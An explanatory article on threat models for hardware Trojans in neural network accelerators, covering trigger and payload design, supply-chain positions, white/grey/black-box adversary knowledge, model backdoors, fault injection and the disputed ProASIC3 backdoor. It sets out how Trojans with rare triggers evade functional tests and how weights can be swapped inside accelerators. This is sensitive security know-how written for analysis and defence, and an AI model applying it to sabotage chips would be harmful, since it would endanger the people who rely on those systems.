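# Threat models for hardware Trojans in neural network chips

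## Neural network chips, hardware Trojans and threat models

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuit that has no visible effect until a chosen condition occurs, and then makes the chip misbehave. In a chip that runs a neural network, it can cause a wrong answer on an input the adversary chooses, such as a particular stop sign that a car mistakes for something else. Companies rarely make a chip alone. They rely on design houses, suppliers of ready-made circuit blocks, software tools and a factory, any of which could introduce a Trojan.

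In *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), Clements and Lao gave what they believed to be the first account of such an attack. Researchers have since built several, some of them on real boards. *HAMLOCK* (2025), which describes a new attack, acknowledges that incidents in deep learning accelerators have not been widely observed outside the laboratory. The literature is therefore mostly about what an adversary could do, which depends heavily on the type of adversary assumed.

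### What the chip computes

A neural network performs a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the total. The result is the neuron's activation. For example, a neuron might have weights of 0.5 and −1, a bias of 1, and a function that turns negative totals into zero and leaves other totals unchanged. Inputs of 2 and 3 give 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, so the activation is 0. Inputs of 6 and 3 give 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, so the activation is 1.

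Neurons sit in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its input. One line of notation covers a whole layer:

$$H_l = f_l(W_l \cdot H_{l-1})$$

Here $H_{l-1}$ is the list of activations from the previous layer, $W_l$ is the table of layer $l$'s weights (including biases), $f_l$ is the fixed function, and $H_l$ is the list of activations passed to the next layer. Training sets $W_l$, which then stays the same while the activations change with each input. In the network Clements and Lao used for reading handwritten digits, the first layer has 15,680 neurons and the last has ten, one for each digit.

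Everything after layer $l$ depends on the input only through $H_l$. A malicious circuit that changes a few of the numbers in $H_l$ can therefore make the final answer wrong even if every later layer works as designed.

Chips differ in how they get their weights. A programmable accelerator, such as Google's TPU or Apple's Neural Engine, is a general machine for neural network arithmetic, and its owner loads the weights after manufacture. In *Evil from Within*, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023) point out that the trained network usually does not exist when the factory builds such a chip, and that different companies often make the chip and the network. Even in operation, the accelerator holds little of the network at once. The Xilinx accelerator they studied receives the current layer's weights in pieces and has no record of which network they belong to.

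Designers can instead make the weights part of the circuit. Clements and Lao thought it plausible in 2018 that designers would do this for speed and lower power consumption, and chips with built-in models have since appeared. An adversary with the full design of such a chip has the network itself, whereas someone who tampers with a programmable accelerator at the factory doesn't know what weights it will use.

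### Trigger and payload

A hardware Trojan has a trigger, which is the condition that activates it, and a payload, which is what it does once active. A toy circuit in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Hardware Trojans Design* (2016) shows both. Without the Trojan, the circuit takes two bits, A and B, and outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The Trojan activates when A = B, and its payload outputs B instead of the correct result. The output is wrong only when both bits are 1. When both are 0, B equals the correct output, so testing that input activates the Trojan without revealing it.

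Practical triggers are much rarer than that. *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026) explains that some are combinational and respond to a particular set of simultaneous signals. Others are sequential and need a series of events over many clock cycles, which the circuit tracks with a counter or a small amount of memory.

In a neural network chip, the signals that trigger a Trojan can be activations. Clements and Lao start with an image chosen by the adversary, run it through the early layers, and record the activations $H_{l-1}$ that reach the layer they want to attack. The trigger is a small circuit that recognises those values, and the payload adds a calculated change to $H_l$. They need the network's weights to calculate this change, which is central to the hard-wired case. The image doesn't need a visible mark, because the trigger responds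 only to the activations the image produces.

A trigger does not have to involve the input. *FINN-Tro* (2026) presents a Trojan that uses counters as its trigger. It is hidden in the last layer of an accelerator that an automated tool had generated from a trained network, and it leaves the weights unchanged. Once active, on a periodic or a persistent schedule, it shifts or swaps the scores from which the chip picks its answer. On a real board, it lowered accuracy as intended, with speed close to normal. With this design, the adversary can cause errors but cannot choose which image will trigger them. *FINN-Tro* lists triggers that depend on the input as future work.

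Rare triggers get past ordinary functional tests because these tests compare the chip's outputs with the expected ones, so they can only catch a Trojan that fires during the test. A trigger that fires on one pattern across $n$ wires responds to one of $2^n$ combinations. For 32 wires that is one in about 4.3 billion, and a million random patterns would have roughly a 0.02% chance of hitting it. Eight 8-bit activations make 64 wires, and random testing has almost no chance of finding a trigger that depends on all of them.

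This calculation is slightly too favorable to the adversary because real activations are not random bits. Many are zero and many are correlated, so a carelessly chosen pattern could turn up in normal use. If the input will come through a camera, the adversary also wants the trigger to tolerate some variation, which makes accidental firing more likely. Clements and Lao compared their altered networks with the originals on the standard test images and found no disagreement in any setting. However, they ran those experiments on graphics processors rather than a manufactured chip, so the result is stronger evidence that the attack works mathematically than that it can be built in hardware. Functional tests are also only one kind of check, since someone with the circuit description can look for suspicious structures without setting off the trigger.

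### Three attacks that resemble a hardware Trojan

In all four attacks below, a network that normally works gives a bad answer. The attacks differ in what the adversary changed. Running the same input and model file on a different chip that nobody has tampered with distinguishes most of them.

| Attack | What the adversary alters | When | Result on the untouched chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | The input | In use | Still wrong |
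| Model backdoor | The weights | During training, or before the chip loads them | Still wrong |
| Fault injection | The physical state of a working chip | In use | Right |
| Hardware Trojan | The circuit | Before the chip reaches its user | Right |

An adversarial example exploits an error that the unmodified network already makes. The attacker starts from an ordinary input $x$ and searches for a nearby $x^*$ that a person would still recognize correctly but the network misclassifies. This attack is easy to confuse with a Trojan, since Clements and Lao adapted a method for making adversarial examples to find the changes their Trojan's payload needs. They applied it to activations in the middle of the network instead of to the image. Some of their trigger inputs also look almost like legitimate images, so the two attacks can be hard to tell apart from the outside.

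A model backdoor is hidden behaviour in the weights. The classic way to plant one is to add extra examples to the training data, each with a small pattern added to the image and the adversary's chosen label attached. The trained network then behaves well until the pattern appears. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, defines "trojan" in the machine learning context as a malicious modification to a model. A reader who searches for Trojan attacks on neural networks will therefore find many papers about models running on chips that have not been tampered with.

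Some attacks also cross the boundary between hardware Trojans and model backdoors. Warnecke and colleagues built a Trojan that swaps a few weights inside the accelerator, so the chip runs a backdoored network while the model file stays clean. In *HAMLOCK*, the attacker changes both the weights and the circuit. In a hard-wired chip, the weights are part of the circuitry, so anyone who changes one in the design files has inserted a hardware Trojan, even though its effect would be that of a model backdoor.

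Fault injection disturbs a Trojan-free chip while it runs. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, survey the methods: brief changes to the supply voltage or the clock, electromagnetic pulses, lasers, and Rowhammer, in which software reads the same rows of memory so rapidly that bits in neighbouring rows flip. They estimate that the equipment costs 50 to 600 US dollars for voltage and clock glitches, and 500 to more than 50,000 US dollars for lasers.

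In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) flipped bits in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000 graphics processor and reported accuracy losses of 56% to 80% across five image networks from a single flip. The damage is so large because the flip hits the top bit of a weight's exponent, which in the 16-bit number format these networks used turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768. The attacker doesn't need access to the factory, but does need to share the processor with the victim, and the processor's error-correcting memory has to be off. Hard-wired weights would not be exposed to this attack because they have no rewritable copy, but any activations the chip keeps in ordinary memory could still be.

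### What a threat model is for

The conditions on that attack (a shared processor, ordinary user privileges, error correction off) are a threat model. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) describe a threat model as the conditions under which a defence should hold, together with the guarantee it then gives. They usually expect it to state the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue mainly that stating these limits makes a security claim falsifiable. Without them, "this chip is secure" is either impossible to refute, because its author can always call the attack unfair, or trivial to refute, because an adversary with no limits could replace the chip. If a defence claims to protect against one kind of change, an attack that uses another kind may be important and useful, but it does not refute the claim.

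A threat model needs separate entries for the attacker's knowledge and capability. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) distinguishes what an attacker knows or can observe from what an attacker can alter. With chips, an attacker can easily have one without the other. For example, a factory employee may be able to change any gate on a programmable accelerator without knowing what network it will run, while a competitor may have a copy of every weight but no way to alter the chip.

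The usual three headings are not quite enough for hardware. A threat model for hardware Trojans also has to state where in the supply chain the adversary is, because that position determines most of the rest of the threat model. Research on adversarial examples can simply assume that the adversary is at the network's input. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar change for another kind of AI system, adding position and persistence to knowledge and goal. Borrowing a threat model from mainstream AI security will not fill the gap, since Vassilev and colleagues explicitly leave attacks on the underlying platform to traditional cybersecurity.

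A usable threat model for a hardware Trojan specifies six things: the adversary's goal, position, knowledge of the model, knowledge of the data, knowledge of the circuit, and access after the chip has shipped. In Clements and Lao's attack, the adversary wants the network to give a wrong answer for one trigger input and leave all other answers unchanged. The adversary is in the supply chain of a chip that contains a trained network. They know the architecture and every weight, and they know the circuit from the design files, but they have neither the training data nor the test data. The attack needs no tampering after the chip has shipped, but someone must still present the trigger input to the chip. Without knowing the weights, the adversary could not calculate the payload in this way.

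Changing a single assumption can also determine whether a defence works. Suppose a car reads traffic signs with a neural network loaded into a programmable accelerator. Before each journey, the car computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the model file and compares it with a trusted value. Assume first that the adversary can rewrite the file but cannot touch the chip, the check or the trusted value. The defence then works because any altered weight changes the fingerprint, even if the adversary knows exactly how the check operates. Carlini and colleagues say a defender should assume the adversary has this knowledge.

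An adversary could alter the accelerator before it leaves the supply chain and later load a few replacement weights into it. The chip swaps these in after the model's original weights arrive, and the car then reads a marked stop sign as a right-of-way sign. Warnecke and colleagues demonstrated this attack on the Xilinx accelerator. A cryptographic check of the model file cannot detect it, because the model never changes outside the chip and the file's fingerprint still matches. If the weights were hard-wired, the car would have no model file to check, and the defender would have to find a way to inspect the circuit.

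## Where in the supply chain the adversary sits

A chip passes between companies in several forms, and what an adversary can alter depends largely on which form they receive. *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (2023), a study by Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues for Germany's cybersecurity innovation agency, traces these forms from the first specification to the finished device.

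The chip's owner begins with a written specification. Engineers turn it into code in a hardware description language, which defines the data the chip stores and how those data change at each tick of the clock. Design software converts the code into a netlist, a list of the chip's gates and the connections between them. Other software then positions the gates and routes the wires to produce the layout, the geometric drawing from which a foundry (a factory that manufactures other companies' designs) makes the chip. Other firms then test the chips, package them, mount them on boards and sell them.

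Owners usually buy some third-party IP cores, which are ready-made circuit blocks, and fit them into the larger design. A core may arrive as code, a netlist or a layout, and code is the easiest to read. Some owners also hand their code or netlist to an outside design house, which produces the layout.

| Position | What the adversary holds | What the adversary can change | Who could notice later |
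|---|---|---|---|
| IP core vendor | Its own core, as code, netlist or layout | Anything inside that core | The designer who buys the core, most easily if it comes as code |
| Design house | The code or netlist of the whole chip, then the layout | Any part of the design, including the test circuitry | The owner, by comparing the layout with the files it sent |
| Design software | Every file that engineers open with it | The output file, through an automatic change | An engineer who checks the output with another company's tool |
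| Foundry | The full layout, the masks and the new chips | Gates and wires, or the doping of existing transistors | The owner, by examining finished chips |
| Testing and packaging | Finished chips and the tests for them | The package, for example by adding an antenna, and the reported test results | The device maker, by opening or X-raying samples |
| Distribution | Packaged chips and whole devices | Which chip the customer receives | The device maker or operator, by checking that the chip is genuine |
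| Operation | The working device, its inputs and any model file it loads | Inputs and loaded weights, but normally not the circuit | The operator, through logs and file checks |

Masks are the stencils that transfer the layout onto silicon, and doping is the treatment that sets a transistor's electrical properties. An adversary who changes only the doping adds no gates.

Comparing files is a poor way to catch a Trojan that enters early in the supply chain. Each company can check its output against the file it received, for example by confirming that a netlist computes the same function as the code, but if the code already contained the Trojan, the netlist will too and the check will pass. If the foundry adds the Trojan, the design's owner still has the clean layout and can in principle compare a finished chip with it. However, a reviewer looking for a Trojan is much more likely to understand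 a circuit from its code than from its layout.

Sisejkovic and colleagues rank the positions with two scores. $E$ stands for the effort of inserting a Trojan tailored to the design, and $I$ for its potential impact:

$$E = \frac{\kappa}{\tau}, \qquad I = \tau \cdot \delta$$

Here $\kappa$ is a rating of how much reverse engineering the adversary must do, from 1 for code to 3 for a layout and 5 for a finished device. The value of $\tau$ is 1 for work done on the owner's premises and 2 for work done at an outside company, where the owner cannot supervise it, while $\delta$ is 2 if the adversary has direct access to the design and 1 otherwise. A dishonest engineer at an outside design house who holds the code scores 0.5 for effort and 4 for impact. A foundry employee with the layout scores 1.5 for effort and 4 for impact, and one of the owner's own engineers with the code scores 1 and 2. An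 infected core that the owner installs as code in-house scores 1 on both. The team concludes that outside design houses and foundries pose the greatest threat.

The team assigned these numbers as grades, so 1.5 does not mean three times the work of 0.5. The low impact score for bought-in cores also fits neural network chips badly. It is based on the core being a side component of someone else's design, but the core can be the accelerator itself. For example, the Xilinx accelerator that Warnecke and colleagues attacked is a commercial IP core, and a Trojan inside it sits in the hardware that does the network's arithmetic.

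### The seven standard attack models

Most research on hardware Trojans divides the supply chain more coarsely. *Hardware Trojans* (Xiao, Forte and colleagues, 2016), a survey of the field's first decade, considers three companies: the IP vendor, the developer who combines cores into a chip, and the foundry. Each is either trusted or untrusted, which gives eight combinations, or seven attack models after excluding the one in which all three are trusted. *Hardware Trojan* (Tehranipoor, 2021), a set of lecture slides by one of the survey's co-authors, reprints the list.

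| Model | IP vendor | Chip developer | Foundry | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Untrusted | Trusted | Trusted | Bought-in core |
| B | Trusted | Trusted | Untrusted | Outsourced manufacture |
| C | Trusted | Untrusted | Trusted | Malicious design software or rogue employee |
| D | Untrusted | Untrusted | Untrusted | Chip bought off the shelf |
| E | Untrusted | Untrusted | Trusted | Untrusted design house |
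| F | Untrusted | Trusted | Untrusted | Developer with no factory of its own |
| G | Trusted | Untrusted | Untrusted | Untrusted developer using trusted cores |

Xiao and colleagues consider model A very common, since a developer can hardly produce every core in-house. Academics have heavily studied model B, in which an attacker at the foundry alters the masks to add, remove or change gates. The attacker can do this blindly, causing random failures, or reverse-engineer the layout first to cause a chosen malfunction.

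Which model applies depends on who is assessing the threat. A company that designs a chip from its own cores and sends it to an outside foundry faces model B. A hospital that buys the same chip inside a scanner faces model D because it has no reason to trust any of the companies that made it. A claim that the chip is secure "against an untrusted foundry" may therefore be useful to the designer but give the hospital very little assurance.

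The list does not specify whether untrusted companies cooperate. Model F covers a core vendor and a foundry whether they act independently or together, although they are much more dangerous together. According to Sisejkovic and colleagues, researchers typically assume that malicious parties do not cooperate. They think cooperation may be more likely when the attack has a specific target. In their hypothetical attack on an aeroplane, an employee of the chip's owner reveals what the chip is for, the design house inserts a Trojan that waits for a radio signal, the assembly firm hides an antenna in the package, and someone at the aircraft builder installs the chip in the chosen plane. They give no evidence that anyone has done this, and they list its likelihood as an open question.

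The list has no column for testers, distributors, operators or outsiders who intercept design files between two companies. Warnecke and colleagues count such outsiders among the possible attackers. Design software appears only under model C, as if it belonged to the chip developer, although another company usually makes it and may sell it to many developers. Anyone who uses one of the seven letters to specify a threat model still has to describe these parties separately.

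### Suppliers of models and compilers

Neural networks add two more parties to the supply chain, one of which is the supplier of the trained model. Developers can download networks from public repositories such as Hugging Face. Whoever trained such a network knows every weight and could have planted a model backdoor in it, but may never see a chip's design files.

When a backdoored model runs on a programmable accelerator, the backdoor stays in the model file, where the owner can look for it or replace the file. If the weights are hard-wired, the backdoor ends up in the silicon even if every company in the chip's supply chain is honest. Comparing the chip with its design won't reveal the backdoor, because the chip computes exactly what the model file specified. This is still a model backdoor and not a hardware Trojan, since nobody altered the intended circuit. A threat model that covers only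 chip design and manufacture would miss it.

*HAMLOCK*, in which the attacker changes both the weights and the circuit, considers two ways for the model to reach a malicious manufacturer. In one, the victim downloads a network that the attacker has already altered and that must pass the repository's inspections. In the other, the victim trains a clean network and sends it to the manufacturer, who alters it. The victim trusts its own model and does not inspect it. Training a network in-house therefore does not protect against this attack if the owner gives the weights to an untrusted manufacturer.

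The other new party is the maker of the compiler, the software that turns a trained model into a circuit. For some chips, the compiler produces a hardware description. For an FPGA, a chip whose circuit the owner configures after manufacture, the tools' final output is the configuration file. Whoever controls this software can read all the weights and change the circuit that processes them. *HAMLOCK* gives the example of a malicious toolchain that tampers with how weights are assigned to the FPGA's memory blocks, and the FINN-Tro attack hides its Trojan in hardware that such a compiler generated.

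Ordinary design software gives an adversary less information about the target circuit than a model compiler does. Sisejkovic and colleagues note that inserting a Trojan through such software takes a high level of automation, presumably because the software's maker cannot know what designs customers will feed into it. A model compiler receives only neural networks, and its maker knows in advance how it will build each layer and where the final scores will leave the circuit. A customer could compare the compiled circuit's answers with the original model's on the same inputs, but a Trojan with a rare trigger would pass this test.

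### Why position does not settle knowledge

A foundry that makes a programmable accelerator holds the full layout. With enough reverse engineering, its staff could locate the multipliers, the memory and the output stage. But they would not know which network the chip will run, since often nobody has trained it yet. If the same foundry makes a chip with hard-wired weights, its files contain the network, although the staff would have to recover it from the layout's geometry. In *HAMLOCK*, the manufacturer knows the weights because the customer sent the model. Yet all three adversaries could work at the same factory and have the same power to alter a chip.

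Sisejkovic and colleagues classify Trojans by whether the adversary needs to reverse-engineer the design. In one of their examples, an adversary who understands nothing about the chip adds a gate that inverts a random wire when a control bit is set. Such a Trojan can go into any design at any stage, but its effect might be trivial or conspicuous, and it might never fire. In another example, a Trojan halts a processor when a particular sequence of instructions arrives. To build it, the adversary has to know the processor's instruction set, find the circuit that decodes instructions, and know what the processor will be used for.

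Understanding the circuit of a neural network chip is not enough to design a Trojan with a precise effect on the network's output. An engineer could know the purpose of every gate in a programmable accelerator and still be unable to predict how inverting one wire would change the way the network classifies a stop sign, because that depends on the weights.

The missing knowledge can also come later, or from someone else. Warnecke and colleagues point out that one person can alter the hardware and another can construct the backdoor, without either knowing the other's work in detail. In the aeroplane example, the design house learns the chip's purpose from a leak. A threat model that describes the adversary only as "an untrusted foundry" therefore doesn't specify whether the attacker can aim for a particular wrong answer, which may be what the reader most needs to know.

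### The record of real incidents

In January 2023, Sisejkovic and colleagues knew of no confirmed hardware Trojan outside research, though they mention speculation that Trojans caused a Syrian radar system to miss an incoming airstrike.

A better documented claim concerns the ProASIC3, a military-grade FPGA sold by Actel and later by Microsemi. Skorobogatov and Woods (2012), in *Breakthrough Silicon Scanning Discovers Backdoor in Military Chip*, reported a backdoor that gave access to the chip's configuration. They said the backdoor was in the silicon, not in firmware loaded onto the chip. They found it among additional functions of the JTAG interface, a standard port for testing a chip's internals. Manufacturers often encrypt or destroy such ports after testing to prevent data extraction. The researchers said they extracted the backdoor's key in one day and that the same key worked across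 the ProASIC3 and three related product families.

Microsemi disputed this account. In a reply that Schneier (2012) quotes in part in *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips*, the company cited a security setting that blocks all passcode access to the configuration, including what it called the "internal test facility". According to SecurityWeek, the company also said that it checks shipped devices to make sure the feature is disabled. SecurityWeek asked what type of device the researchers had tested. The researchers answered that customers had to program a special fuse to protect the backdoor properly and that Microsemi did not tell them this.

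Much of the early coverage concerned the accusation that Chinese manufacturers had planted backdoors. In *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, Skorobogatov recounts that a draft became public by accident on 28 May 2012 and that blogs took it as proof. He rejected that reading. ZDNet's *China not behind US military chip backdoor* reports that he found China had no part in it and that the chip's own manufacturer had inserted the function.

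The case is weak evidence for the attacks that most threat models describe. If the function was a test facility that Microsemi normally disabled, it was not malicious, so it was not a hardware Trojan. If it was a deliberate backdoor, the company selling the chip put it there. That is a danger to customers under model D, but it does not show that a foundry or core vendor sabotaged someone else's design. *HAMLOCK* cites silicon backdoors in military-grade FPGAs as documented cases that support its threat model, but they support only the narrower claim that a chip can ship with powerful functions its buyers don't know about. *HAMLOCK* also acknowledges that incidents involving deep learning accelerators have not been widely observed in the field.

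The lack of confirmed cases gives no basis for estimating how common hardware Trojans are. Sisejkovic and colleagues argue that Trojans are extremely hard to catch when many companies in several countries work on one chip, and that a company that found one might keep quiet to protect its business. Both points are plausible, and a well-made trigger would make the Trojan even harder to find. But there would also be no confirmed cases if nobody had ever carried out such an attack.

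### Who could mount such an attack

Warnecke and colleagues acknowledge that their attack requires significant capabilities. The adversary has to tamper with the accelerator, gain access to a working device, and extract its model before loading the backdoor. They consider this realistic for nation-states and multinational corporations, and are particularly concerned about military and aerospace systems. The attack in the aeroplane example also requires a capable adversary, since it needs people in four organisations and a great deal of planning. If this argument is right, it might be reasonable to leave hardware Trojans out of the threat model for a cheap consumer camera.

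One person may well be enough to carry out the attack. Warnecke and colleagues write that "a single rogue entity often suffices" for a successful Trojan attack. An entity could be a whole company, but other researchers include individuals. Xiao and colleagues put rogue designers under model C, and Sisejkovic and colleagues list dishonest employees at every stage from the owner to the equipment maker. Sisejkovic and colleagues also cite a demonstration in which standard design tools inserted Trojans automatically, so the work may not require rare skills. *HAMLOCK* also describes the technical barrier as low, because its Trojan only has to compare a few bits.

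Much of this disagreement comes from treating the insertion of a Trojan as if it were the complete attack. One employee with access to the design files could plausibly add a few gates. Causing a chosen error in a chosen device years later is much harder if the chip is a programmable accelerator, because the employee doesn't know which model the chip will run and would need some way to reach the device after it ships. A lone foundry worker could still sabotage such a chip at random, but that attack is less useful.

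Hard-wired weights make a lone employee a much more plausible adversary. An engineer at the design house may have the weights, the circuit and permission to edit both on one computer. After the chip ships, the engineer or an accomplice only needs to give it the trigger input. The main uncertainty is whether colleagues would catch the change. Laboratory demonstrations show that Trojans can be built, but they give little evidence of how many would get past code review, access logs and the other controls of a working company.

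A state could recruit or bribe a single engineer instead of infiltrating a whole supply chain, so limiting what one employee can change without a second person's approval would help against both states and individuals acting alone.

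## What the adversary knows: white-box, grey-box and black-box

An adversary's position determines which files they hold, but what they can do with those files also depends on what they know about the target. AI security researchers usually describe this knowledge with one of three labels. A white-box attacker knows the target's internals fully, a grey-box attacker knows them partially, and a black-box attacker sees only the target's inputs and outputs.

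In their 2025 taxonomy for NIST, Vassilev and colleagues define these terms more precisely. Their white-box attacker has full knowledge of the machine learning system, including its training data, architecture and hyperparameters (settings that the developers choose, such as the number of layers). This definition also covers attackers who know which defences they face. Their black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the system, but may be able to submit inputs and see the predictions. Grey-box covers the range between the two. Their examples are an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights, and one who knows both but not the training data.

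Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical, because they use only the interfaces open to ordinary users. They regard white-box access as a very strong assumption that is mainly useful for testing a system against the worst case. *Divided We Fall* (2025), a paper on defending networks against adversarial examples, claims that real adversaries cannot get such access. This may be true of a network that runs on its owner's servers. But if a chip has hard-wired weights, it is realistic to assume that anyone who holds its design files knows all the weights, though not the training data.

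### The disagreement over grey-box

Researchers disagree about whether a white-box attacker must have the training data. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020, still updated), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, requires complete knowledge of the architecture, the weights and the categories the network can output, but does not mention training data. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, requires only the architecture and the weights. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021) and NIST both include the training data. Someone who has every weight but no training data is therefore a white-box attacker by MITRE's definition and a grey-box attacker by NIST's.

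The same disagreement appears in research on hardware Trojans. Clements and Lao call their adversary grey-box because it has the architecture and every weight but no data. *HAMLOCK* uses the term white-box for an attacker that has the architecture, all the weights and a handful of clean inputs, which a hardware vendor would need to check the chip's performance.

The two adversaries know the same things about the model. The HAMLOCK attacker has slightly more data, but a handful of inputs is much less than a training set, so both are grey-box under NIST's definition. Both are white-box under MITRE's definition, provided they know what each output of the network stands for, which they would need to know to aim for a particular wrong answer. Each definition puts both adversaries in the same class, so the difference in labels comes from the researchers' choice of words.

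Other papers use "grey-box" even more broadly. In *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a grey-box attacker can know the architecture, the weights and the training data, and lacks only knowledge of the defence. *Bit-Flip Fault Attack* (2025), which describes a fault injection attack on an accelerator, uses the term for an adversary who has physical access to the accelerator but knows nothing about the model, the training data or the hyperparameters. A claim that a chip withstands "grey-box attackers" could therefore refer to either of these very different adversaries.

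"Black-box" has a similar problem. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of research on adversarial examples, warns that researchers use the term inconsistently and asks them to specify exactly how much access they allow. The survey of attacks on Windows malware detectors asks the same of anyone who describes a grey-box attack. A threat model can keep the labels as shorthand, but it still needs a full description of the adversary's access.

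### Model, data and circuit

One way to give that description is to list the adversary's knowledge item by item. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of ten years of research on attacks against machine learning, writes it as

$$\theta = (D, X, f, w)$$

where $D$ is the training data, $X$ is the set of input features the system uses, $f$ is the learning algorithm (including the kind of network) and $w$ is the trained weights. A hat over a letter means that the attacker has only an estimate or a substitute. A white-box attacker has all four without hats. The review's typical grey-box attacker has $(\hat{D}, X, f, \hat{w})$. This attacker knows the kind of network, collects similar data, and trains a substitute network to estimate the weights. Clements and Lao's grey-box adversary is in almost the opposite situation, with the exact weights and no data.

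The review's notation for a black-box attacker puts hats on all four letters, but the attacker still has some knowledge of what each letter stands for. Anyone who attacks a network that recognises animals knows that its developers trained it on pictures of animals. Similarly, an adversary who has "no data" about a chip for reading traffic signs knows that its network was trained on pictures of traffic signs, and can easily photograph some.

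For a chip, the list needs a fifth item, $C$, for the circuit. Grouping the features, algorithm and weights as "the model" reduces the list to three items, the model, the data and the circuit. If an adversary can have full, partial or no knowledge of each, there are 27 combinations, too many to distinguish with only the labels white-box, grey-box and black-box.

Each kind of knowledge helps with a different part of building a Trojan. Knowing the model, the adversary can calculate which activations a trigger input will produce and how to change them to get the wrong answer. Knowing the data, the adversary can estimate how often the trigger would fire by accident and whether the owner's tests would set it off. Knowing the circuit, the adversary can tell which wires carry a given activation, and when. The timing matters because many accelerators use the same multiplier for one neuron after another,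 so a wire that carries the right value in one clock cycle may carry an unrelated value in the next.

Partial knowledge can also mislead an attacker. In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018), Suciu and colleagues separately vary what an attacker knows and which parts of the input the attacker can change. Vassilev and colleagues cite this paper as a framework for classifying grey-box attacks. One test in the paper used the method for making adversarial examples that Clements and Lao later adapted for their Trojan. When attackers did not know all the features, the attack still seemed to work on their own copy of the classifier but rarely worked on the real one.

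That experiment altered inputs and used no Trojan, so it is only indirect evidence about chips. It does suggest why exact weights are so valuable. An adversary who has them can test a planned change on the victim's actual network before fabrication, whereas one with a substitute network may not discover a mistake until the Trojan is in silicon and can't be corrected.

An adversary often knows the training data because it has a second role in the supply chain. *Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) concerns chips whose neurons communicate through brief pulses. Its adversary supplies the hardware and also trains the client's network as a cloud service, so the client hands over a proprietary dataset.

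What an adversary knows can also change during an attack. No single label fits the adversary described by Warnecke and colleagues, who knows nothing about the network when altering the accelerator but has every weight when loading the backdoor. This adversary never needs the training data.

### A foundry with a netlist and a working chip

An adversary can know a circuit's full structure and still have to treat a working chip as a black box. *Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studies a foundry in this position. The chip's owner has used logic locking, which makes parts of the circuit depend on a secret key withheld from the foundry. With the wrong key, those parts give wrong results for some inputs.

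The foundry reverse-engineers the layout to recover the netlist, so it knows every gate but not the key. It then buys a working, unlocked chip on the open market. It cannot read the key from this chip, but it can feed the chip inputs and record the correct outputs. The attack then relies on choosing a particular wrong key. The foundry has no training data and might not be the party that loads the model onto the chip.

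A black-box attacker has more access here than in NIST's taxonomy. Black-box attackers on a neural network normally see only the final prediction. Xu and colleagues assume that the chip's scan chain, the test circuitry for setting and reading values inside the chip, is enabled. The foundry can therefore send inputs directly to a locked block, such as a single multiplier. A multiplier that takes two 8-bit numbers has only 65,536 possible input pairs, so the foundry could try them all, whereas it could not try every image a network might receive.

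The steps of this attack also require different knowledge. According to Xu and colleagues, the attacker does not need white-box access to the model to get it onto the altered chips, since the user or a distributor may load it. To find the harmful key, they treat it like an extra weight and train it by backpropagation, the usual method for training a network. This would ordinarily require the real weights or a good substitute. A threat model that only describes how the model gets onto the chip would miss this requirement.

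The table lists what each adversary knows, without labels.

| Adversary | Model | Data | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clements and Lao | Architecture and all weights | None | Design of the chip |
| *HAMLOCK* | Architecture and all weights | A few clean inputs | Netlist or layout, or an FPGA's memory layout and data paths |
| Warnecke and colleagues, altering the chip | None | None | Design files of the accelerator |
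| Warnecke and colleagues, loading the backdoor | Full model, taken from a device | None needed | Design files of the accelerator |
| Xu and colleagues | Not needed to load it, but probably needed to find the key | No training data | Netlist without the key, plus a working chip |
| *Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* | Architecture, and control of the training | The client's dataset | Design of the accelerator |

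### What defenders can see

Researchers apply the same labels to defenders. HAMLOCK assumes that a public repository can run both white-box checks on a model file, which examine the network's internals, and black-box tests, which use only its inputs and outputs. It assumes that the buyer of the finished device can run only black-box tests. It argues that checking the weights inside a returned device is practically impossible, because the chip may receive its weights only when it runs or hold them internally from manufacture, and an FPGA's configuration file is usually encrypted. This seems right for an ordinary buyer, but less convincing for the chip's designer, who can compare a finished chip with a clean layout.

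An adversary may therefore know a chip better than its owner does. An owner who trained the network knows the model and the data completely, and so knows what the chip should compute, but has to test or physically examine the chip to find out what it actually computes.

Buyers should run black-box tests on the device even if the model file has already passed them. In the HAMLOCK attack, the altered model gives correct answers on its own, even when the trigger is present, and the wrong answers appear only when it runs on the device. Testing the device could reveal the attack, but only if one of the test inputs contains the trigger.

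Buyers of third-party IP cores face a similar problem. Warnecke and colleagues point out that some methods for checking a circuit require the tester to know its internals well enough to choose which signals to watch. The core's vendor has this knowledge, but in one version of their scenario the vendor is the attacker.

Defenders have one advantage in that they can act last. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* recommends specifying whether the attacker or the defender moves first. An adversary must commit to a fixed Trojan before the chip is manufactured, while the owner can choose new tests after the chip arrives. This advantage disappears if the adversary knows the tests in advance, as a dishonest testing company might. It is smaller against the Trojan that Warnecke and colleagues built, because the adversary can program it after the chip has shipped.

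### The six-part statement

A six-part statement specifies the whole threat model, from the adversary's goal to their access after the chip has shipped. Each kind of knowledge has its own entry, so the reader does not have to guess which definition of "grey-box" applies.

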